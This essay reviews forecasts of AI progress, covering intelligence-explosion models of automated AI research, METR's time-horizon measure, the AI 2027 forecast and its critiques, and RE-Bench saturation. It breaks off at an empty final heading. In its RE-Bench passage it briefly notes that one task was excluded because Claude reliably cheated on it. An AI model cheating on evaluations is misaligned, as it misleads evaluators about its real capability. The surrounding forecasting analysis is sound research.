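Here A is software quality, meaning the effective compute that each FLOP provides, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the research input, or how much research gets done per year. The exponent λ describes how adding researchers affects the rate of progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

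With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β), so each improvement slows later ones. Steady progress therefore requires a growing number of researchers. If research input grows at a constant rate, software eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Economists call this ratio the returns to research and write it as r, which is unrelated to the r in the earlier feedback equation. An r of 2 means each doubling of research input brings two doublings of software.

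Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the earlier feedback equation, with λ − β as the strength of the feedback. If λ is greater than β (r > 1), each doubling of software takes less time than the last, even without new chips or human researchers. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows. Davidson called the accelerating case a "software-only singularity" and thought it more likely than not.

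Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's chips could run enough AIs to do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that the chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, that a model produces about 500,000 tokens to do a day's research work, and that an expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

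*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of r and adds a new one. One of the two estimates for computer vision comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which presents a model that also limits how good software can get. The last column below shows what each central estimate would imply after full automation if λ were 1.

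| Field | Central r | Range | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
| Running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |

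Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. Davidson's 2023 figure was 1.25, so better data have hardly changed the central estimates.

Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. They average three fields of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes each doubling take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after 17 months. The λ is suspiciously high, because a value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. But setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same only lengthens the 17 months to about 23, so the conclusion that progress could accelerate quickly doesn't depend on the high λ.

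A bigger worry is that companies' compute was growing rapidly in the years that the estimates cover. Some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips. If so, r would be lower once the number of chips stops growing. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they also give reasons why r could be higher, such as that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

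### Before AI does all the research

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Tadepalli asks what it takes for progress to accelerate while people still do part of the research, and separates two kinds of improvement that A combines. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do. The distinction matters because greater efficiency can't make up for missing capability, just as adding more first-year students can't replace an outstanding researcher.

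Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough, because the tasks left to people limit overall progress if only efficiency improves, and the same chips have to cover more and more tasks if only capability does. Tadepalli works out a version of r for each and gets 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. With the inputs varied over their plausible ranges, both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. The more useful result is that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

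Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research is to sustaining itself. They multiply three numbers: the returns to research, the increase in research output when AI becomes more capable, and the increase in capability when algorithms improve. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. They put the returns at 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third number is about 6.5 when capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the product to reach 1, a one-point rise in the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is 9%, which makes the product about 0.6.

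Other growth estimates could easily overturn that result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, which would make the product about 0.95. At tenfold, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the product is 1.2. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would lower the product. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

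AI can also speed up its own development through hardware, by designing better chips and earning money to pay for more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip technology 65% and greater chip production 80%. The higher figure for chip technology fits Davidson's finding that research spending has brought much larger returns in hardware than in software. In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), output goes to infinity within six years when software research is fully automated along with only 5% of the work in other sectors. The hardware loops are slower than the software loop, though, because building factories takes years.

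### Smooth progress and bottlenecks

Davidson assumes that the share of tasks AI can do rises smoothly with effective compute. If AI instead improves in jumps, it could cross even a wide gap almost at once. He gives about a 6% chance to a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. In a companion post, he argues that takeoff could be fast even if progress is continuous, with about a 15% chance that it lasts less than a year.

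The curve could also be too steep. In chess, Go and checkers, AI took decades to get from the level of weak human players to that of the best. Davidson answers that those games attracted less investment, that AI wasn't speeding up the research, and that skill varies less among people paid to do a job than among everyone who plays a game. These are fair points, but they don't establish how wide the gap is for paid work, which is one of the most important inputs.

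A more technical objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and AI labour may be a poor substitute for it. Whitfill and Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if labour and compute are strong enough complements, a fixed number of chips puts a ceiling on research input, however many AI researchers there are. Software can then accelerate by itself only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone would have been enough to cause an explosion.

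Eth and Davidson reply in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better algorithms have also reduced the compute that experiments need. This helps only if experiments don't have to grow with the largest training runs. Better algorithms raise the effective compute of those runs by the same factor, so an experiment that must use a fixed fraction of the largest run's effective compute takes as much of the company's actual compute as before. Chan and colleagues accept this and suggest a better solution, which is to learn from small experiments what will work at large scale. Researchers can already do this to some extent, but nobody knows how far it will go. Davidson's 2023 model included a limit from experiment compute, so the dispute is over how tight that limit is.

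Training time is another constraint. In the example with the 4.5-month doubling, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, whereas a large training run can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time each pass through the feedback loop takes shrinks towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each new generation of AI can bring a larger gain than the one before. Developers can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. A minimum training time therefore rules out the infinity in the equations, which hardly anyone takes literally, but not a very fast takeoff.

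The acceleration could also run out, or fail to spread. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of its own development that it is good at and then has to wait for the rest. For example, if the code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, it can become at most twice as efficient. Other abilities might lag for lack of data, as people with long timelines expect. A model can practise mathematics and coding on problems whose answers a computer can check, but in biology it may have to wait for laboratory results. A self-sustaining acceleration in software could then stop well short of Davidson's 100%.

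## The length of tasks AI can complete

Effective compute measures what goes into a model, so anyone who extrapolates it still has to guess what the finished model will be able to do. METR's time horizon avoids that guess because it is based on tasks that models have already attempted. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and within weeks it had become one of the main inputs to AI 2027.

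### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

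METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human times. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times.

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits a curve to this decline:

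probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. With a ratio of five, β is about 0.86, and making a task five times shorter multiplies the odds of success by four. A model with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes would succeed at 94% of 4-minute tasks, 80% of 20-minute tasks and 20% of 500-minute tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) expresses the gap between the two horizons as a delay. If horizons double every seven months, tasks that models complete half the time today will be completed 80% of the time about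 14 months later.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success rate on tasks of that length, and its chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

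The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended, as METR (2026) clarified in a note on the measure's limitations. When models solve a task, they are usually much faster than people. The human times are for people new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. When METR asked contractors to fix problems in its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

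### Doubling times and the top of the scale

The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential trend to the models in between and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. They projected that the 50% horizon would pass one month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They noted that models since 2024 seemed to be improving faster than the trend.

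In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1, with 228 tasks, after adding 73, dropping 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human completion times for only five of the 31.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon in version 1.1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
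| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

(METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, which changed some of its estimates.)

Changing the set of tasks shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 by a fifth, from 165 days to 131 (with an interval of 107 to 161), even though the models were the same. GPT-4 did worse on the new tasks than before and GPT-5 did better, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models.

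The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 4.3 times the bottom, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the 131-day doubling time. The slope is more certain than any single horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises the estimates for all models together. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

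But a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared that with how long it takes a person. For tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but their result suggests that some of the growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 required little improvement in ability.

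To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails about half the time, but by 2026 version 1.1 had few such tasks for the strongest models. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours and used scores on other benchmarks to predict 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it could establish only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, and warned that any measurement above that was unreliable.

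METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from o3's 110 minutes, as in the original trend, it would have reached only about 12 hours by November, so the faster trend of 2024 has continued.

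### The AI 2027 calculation

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used METR's trend to estimate when a company would have a superhuman coder. They made the definition precise: with 5% of its compute, the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. They called the approach time-horizon extension. (They also had a second method, benchmarks and gaps, which Lifland trusted more.)

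| Input | Central value | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | No range |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Horizon required (Lifland) | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon required (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

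The horizons are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the trend was exponential, a 45% chance that it was superexponential and a 10% chance that it was slowing down. Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

A single run with Lifland's central values and the superexponential curve goes as follows. Ten years of work is 20,000 hours, which is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, so the horizon has to double 16.3 times. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, this would take 73 months. With shrinking doublings it takes:

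4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) ÷ 0.1 = 37 months

Adding 4 months for speed and cost gives 41 months of progress at the 2024 pace. But AI speeds up the research along the way. Lifland and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to compute. Lifland assumed that AI made algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time the superhuman coder arrived. Overall progress therefore accelerates from 1.05 to 4.75 times the 2024 pace, and the 41 months shrink to about 21 in the published code. Subtracting the 1.2-month lead of internal models puts the superhuman coder in November 2026.

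The next table repeats the calculation with Jurkovic's threshold and with the exponential curve, keeping everything else the same.

| Horizon required | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | March 2027 | July 2026 |
| 10 years | June 2028 | November 2026 |

Lifland's threshold is more than 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, but on the superexponential curve it delays the superhuman coder by only four months. Both superexponential dates have passed without a superhuman coder. That doesn't refute the forecast, which was a spread of dates produced by drawing inputs at random from the ranges thousands of times. Lifland's median from this method was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. After allowing for everything the models left out, Lifland's overall median was 2030.

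### Which horizon would automate coding

The human level is hard to use as a threshold because people don't have a time horizon in the way that models do. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, from the AI Futures Project, points out that a good programmer can write both short and long programs, while a bad one can't write either. People handle a long project by breaking it into parts, noticing mistakes and learning what they need as they go, so no particular length marks the limit of their ability. METR's method, applied literally, gives its human participants a horizon of only 60 to 90 minutes. The AI Futures Project thinks this is mostly because people gave up on difficult tasks that they had little reason to finish.

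Kwa and colleagues chose one month for their projection, partly because new employees take about that long to get oriented and start being useful. An AI with a one-month horizon might therefore be able to pick up the background knowledge that METR's tasks leave out. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months for similar reasons.

Lifland thought an AI would need to handle six-month projects in real work, but raised this to ten years on METR's scale. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real projects often lack. The people who set the human times were competent, but they did not know the code and were not the best engineers at an AI company. An AI with a six-month horizon on METR's tasks could therefore have a much shorter one in real work. The upper end of Lifland's range, 1,200 years, allows for the possibility that the tasks are a very poor guide to real work.

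These choices still make years of difference. If the 50% horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach METR's one-month threshold in mid-2027. Jurkovic and Lifland set their thresholds at 80% success, which adds 2.3 doublings. The 80% horizon would reach 1.5 months in spring 2028 and ten years in spring 2030.

The November update also gave a reason to doubt that any horizon on METR's usual tasks would be enough. Alongside the longer tasks, METR tested models on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI on coding problems by rewarding solutions that pass a test, but rewarding good judgement about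 which evaluation to build is much harder. The horizon on checkable tasks could therefore keep doubling while work that needs judgement slowed the automation of research. Such work would delay a superhuman coder less, because Lifland and Jurkovic's definition covers implementing experiments but not deciding which to run.

### A curve that nearly fixes the date

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast. Its most damaging point was that the superexponential curve makes the horizon infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon, because the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter. The curve therefore reaches every finite threshold by December 2028, even without AI speeding up research.

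If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would need 36 more doublings to reach ten years, but on this curve they would delay the ten-year horizon by only 8 months. The forecast hardly changes when the starting horizon is 60 billion times shorter, so it seems to depend very little on the measurement it starts from.

The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that the length of a doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is. If a doubling takes 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, it must have taken longer at shorter horizons, so lowering the starting horizon also requires lengthening the first doubling. Under this rule, getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would have taken about 160 years, which removes the absurdity.

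The reply is sound, but the forecast still depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach ten years in 51 months instead of 37. If each took 15% less, it would reach ten years in 28 months. The original forecast used 10% in every superexponential run. Titotal also pointed out that many curves fit the past data about equally well but give very different forecasts, and the AI Futures Project agreed.

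Another of titotal's objections exposed a bug. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI had been slowing research down a few years earlier. Lifland had meant to extrapolate the speed-up multiplier minus one, keeping that value from falling below zero, but the code extrapolated the whole multiplier. As a result, the model made algorithmic progress 3.06 times as fast as without AI at the halfway point to the superhuman coder, instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing the bug shifted the median date later by nine months.

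The group also conceded that its case for superexponential growth had been underdeveloped and that one argument for it was wrong. A graph it had shared widely did not come from the model, and the code behind the graph had its own bug. The corrections, together with improvements prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median of Lifland's time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

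The group disagreed that the model was bad, because it thought the only alternative to a rough model was intuition. It moved further from titotal's position on the superexponential curve, deciding that 45% had been too low.

### Whether the trend should curve upwards

Kwa and colleagues make the simplest argument for a superexponential trend. An AI that can do everything expert humans can at the required success rate would have an infinite horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such an AI, the trend must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

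This argument depends on measuring tasks by how long they take people. Because the horizon is defined by tasks that people have completed, it isn't limited by the tasks that will always be too hard for any AI. But METR counts absolute success rather than success relative to people, so an AI could beat people at every length and still have a finite 80% horizon if it succeeded less and less often as tasks got longer. Lifland and Jurkovic raised this possibility in their original forecast. The AI Futures Project now thinks it less likely than an infinite horizon, partly because its own definition of the horizon gives the AI more time and compute for longer tasks.

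The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares how quickly success falls off with task length for models and for METR's human participants. Its author thinks the models had basically caught up by Claude Opus 4.5, which makes a sudden jump to an infinite horizon plausible. But the author finds that trend noisy and prefers to extrapolate ordinary horizons.

Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, its growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before then. The AI Futures Project therefore gives a second argument, based on the skills that longer tasks require. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from thousand-year to two-thousand-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking problems down and correcting mistakes. These latter skills carry over from one long task to another, so an AI that has learned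 them for projects of a few months may need to learn little more for projects of several years.

Lifland tried to quantify this by guessing how hard different steps would be before working out what the guesses implied for the curve. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last. Comparing 1 to 4 weeks with 1 to 4 years implied 30%. So the 10% in the original forecast may have been too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. Lifland describes these intuitions as weak evidence.

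The past data don't settle whether the length of tasks AI can complete is growing exponentially or faster. METR tried several curves on models from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Progress has been faster since then, but a single change of pace could just as well be a switch from one exponential to a faster one. Kwa and colleagues suggested as a possible cause that companies had begun training models to carry out long sequences of actions. They thought this might speed up the trend permanently or give it a single boost.

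Long tasks may also be harder to learn than the argument about skills implies. A company can let a model practise a ten-minute task millions of times, but the model gets far fewer chances to learn from the outcome of a project that takes months. If each new length needs extensive training at that length, doublings could get harder. The case for superexponential growth seems stronger for horizons of years than for the range models have covered so far, so it matters most to forecasters who set a high threshold.

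### From months to effective compute

The April 2025 forecast measured the distance to a superhuman coder in months of progress at the 2024 pace. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced it with the AI Futures Model, in which the horizon depends on effective compute. The first doubling takes a certain number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, written τ, and each later one takes d times as much as the last. For n doublings, the total is:

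orders of magnitude needed = τ × (1 − d^n) ÷ (1 − d)

The central estimate of d is 0.92, so each doubling of the horizon takes 92% as much effective compute as the one before. If d were 1, the horizon would grow exponentially as long as effective compute did.

The rest of the model calculates how fast effective compute grows as companies add training compute and improve their algorithms. Algorithmic progress depends on how many experiments researchers can run and on how well they choose and interpret them, which the group calls research taste. Running experiments takes coding work and compute. As the horizon gets longer, AI does more of the coding. This speeds up the experiments, which leads to better algorithms, more effective compute and an even longer horizon. Once AI has automated coding, most of the further acceleration comes from improvements in research taste.

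As a simplified example, suppose that the horizon depends on effective compute rather than calendar time. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and the horizon currently doubles every six months, the first doubling requires half an order of magnitude of growth in effective compute. Getting from 15 minutes to ten years of work requires 4.6 orders of magnitude, or 4.6 years if AI doesn't speed up the research. But if companies run short of money or chips and effective compute grows only about threefold a year, the same progress takes over nine years.

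The equivalent figure in the April forecast was 37 months, or 3.1 years. About a year of the difference comes from the doubling time, which Lifland had raised from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6 by giving more weight to the long-run trend. The other half-year comes from assuming each doubling is 8% easier than the last, instead of 10%.

The bigger reason for the later dates was that the group expected less help from AI before it could automate coding. The bug had exaggerated that help, which made the median nine months earlier. In May 2025 Lifland had also added diminishing returns to software research, which moved the median 13 months later. The December model kept this more cautious estimate of AI's help. It also assumed that growth in training compute and the number of human researchers would slow, which makes little difference to the date if automation arrives by 2027 but a large difference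 if it takes until the 2030s.

With Lifland's inputs, the new model put the Automated Coder in late 2030. That is more than three years after the original time-horizon forecast's date for the superhuman coder, which is a harder milestone. Lifland's personal median moved less, from 2030 to mid-2032, because Lifland had already allowed in April for the earlier model being too fast. The group had become more confident of superexponential growth, so doubts about it did not cause the later dates.

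### How AI 2027 has held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and found that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, more data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and the overall figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February.

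In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between about mid-2027 and late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff, so they used the AI Futures Model to adjust the 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The individual scores varied widely. OpenAI's revenue had reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario had models reaching 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

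The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the April model in which the superhuman coder arrived on AI 2027's schedule. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace in the faulty graph that most readers had seen. AI 2027's prediction for this variable was therefore either almost exactly right or about 50% too fast, depending on which of its curves counts as the prediction.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. That judgement may already be out of date. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI, discusses a November METR study that found progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz puts this several months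 ahead of AI 2027.

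## Benchmark scores and combined capability indices

Benchmark scores are an older measure of what finished models can do than METR's time horizon, which is fairly new. Companies publish them with almost every release, so there are plenty of data, but a single benchmark is hard to extrapolate because its scores have a limited range. They can't go above 100%, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below that. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions gets 25% on average.

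A straight line through rising scores soon passes 100%. Forecasters therefore usually fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

score = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and m is the date at which the score reaches half the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, going from 50% to 90% takes as long as going from 10% to 50%, and going from 90% to 99% takes slightly longer than either. Once the best models score close to the ceiling, the benchmark is saturated and further progress barely changes their scores. Well below the ceiling, growth looks exponential whatever the ceiling is, so it is hard to tell from early scores when growth will slow.

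### When RE-Bench saturates

AI 2027's second timeline method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from a curve like this. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when AI would saturate RE-Bench, then added the time needed to get from there to a superhuman coder. RE-Bench is METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, such as making training code run faster. A score of 1 matches a reference solution, and higher scores are possible. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, got about 0.6 by making many attempts and keeping the best. That score excludes two of the seven tasks, one because models could succeed by luck and the other because Claude reliably cheated.

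Lifland and Jurkovic counted RE-Bench as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best person could average in eight hours per task. They assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and found that moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the saturation date by around half a year. The table illustrates the effect with an invented example in which the best score doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 over the past year.

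| Assumed ceiling | Years to go from 0.6 to 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | Never |
| 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 1.75 | 2.6 |
| 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2.25 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 1.7 |

Setting the ceiling too high causes little error in the forecast date, but setting it just above the target delays the date a lot. The ceiling of 2.0 looks high, since the benchmark's creators had published estimates of the highest achievable scores that averaged 1.67. In this example, a ceiling of 1.67 would delay the date by about nine months.

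The fitted curve reached saturation in 2026. The forecasters thought the curve was slightly too fast, because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025, so they did not use that date directly. Jurkovic's 80% range for saturation ran from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch both gave an 80% range of September 2025 to January 2031.

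Titotal, the physicist who criticised the time-horizon method, objected to this part too, arguing that the ceiling was an assumption and that a curve levelling off at 0.5 was another possible fit. Lifland agreed that the ceiling was a guess, but saw no reason to give weight to a maximum of 0.5 when reference solutions score 1. Lifland seems right, because a forecaster can't determine the ceiling from early scores and has to use outside knowledge. Titotal also disliked the use of personal judgement in place of the fitted date. Lifland defended the practice but agreed that the forecast should have explained it more clearly.

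A more damaging criticism from titotal was that the saturation dates did not fit the group's own extrapolation of time horizons. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted this and said it was plausible that RE-Bench should not have been in the model. It was partly left over from a version of the model that predated METR's time-horizon paper.

### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

RE-Bench tasks are short, need little knowledge of a large codebase, and let the model check its score at any time. Real work at an AI company is harder in several ways. Lifland and Jurkovic arranged these differences into a series of milestones, each including the ones before it, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace each would take. The table gives their median estimates.

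| Gap | What AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in files totalling over 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
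| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies do | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 agents per human engineer, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters had better data for time horizons and for cost and speed than for the other five gaps. These two account for 25 of Lifland's 42.5 months, and even they involve judgement. With Lifland's central values, the time horizon has to grow from about 2.7 hours to 89 hours, which takes five doublings. At the 4.5 months per doubling that Lifland and Jurkovic took from METR's data, this would take 23 months. They shortened the doubling time to about 3 months, partly because they expected AI to pass the milestone in other respects before its measured horizon got there. That brings the wait down to 15 months. (The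 18 in the table comes from a simulation that also lets the doubling time change.)

The forecasters had hardly any data for estimating the feedback loops gap. Lifland guessed that models would be set back 1 to 18 months on RE-Bench if they could no longer make many attempts and keep the best. Lifland also guessed that this change covered only 5% to 50% of the distance to work that is very hard to check, and that AI would already have covered 50% to 90% of that distance by learning to do month-long projects. OpenAI's o3-mini turned these guesses into a range of 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed roughly right to Lifland. Jurkovic noticed that models' success on METR's messier tasks lagged 7 to 15 months behind their success on tidier ones, but settled on a median of 3 months. FutureSearch's much longer estimate allows for the difficulty of working out what dozens of people in an organisation want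 when their goals are unclear and keep changing.

FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's, and about 31 of those months come from the five gaps with little data. On the time-horizon gap, where there was a trend to extrapolate, FutureSearch expected faster progress than Lifland. Since all the forecasters used the same benchmark and the same list of gaps, the choice of variable can't explain their disagreement.

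As in the time-horizon method, help from AI roughly halves Lifland's estimate of 42.5 months. The model's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028 with Lifland's inputs, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. A revision in May 2025 moved Lifland's median date to March 2030, with an 80% range from February 2026 to 2095. The original December 2028 date was 44 months away when the forecast came out, and the RE-Bench curve covered at most 20 of those months.

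Lifland preferred this method because it makes the gaps explicit instead of accounting for them by raising the required horizon. This makes it easier to see where forecasters disagree, but it doesn't make their guesses more accurate.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

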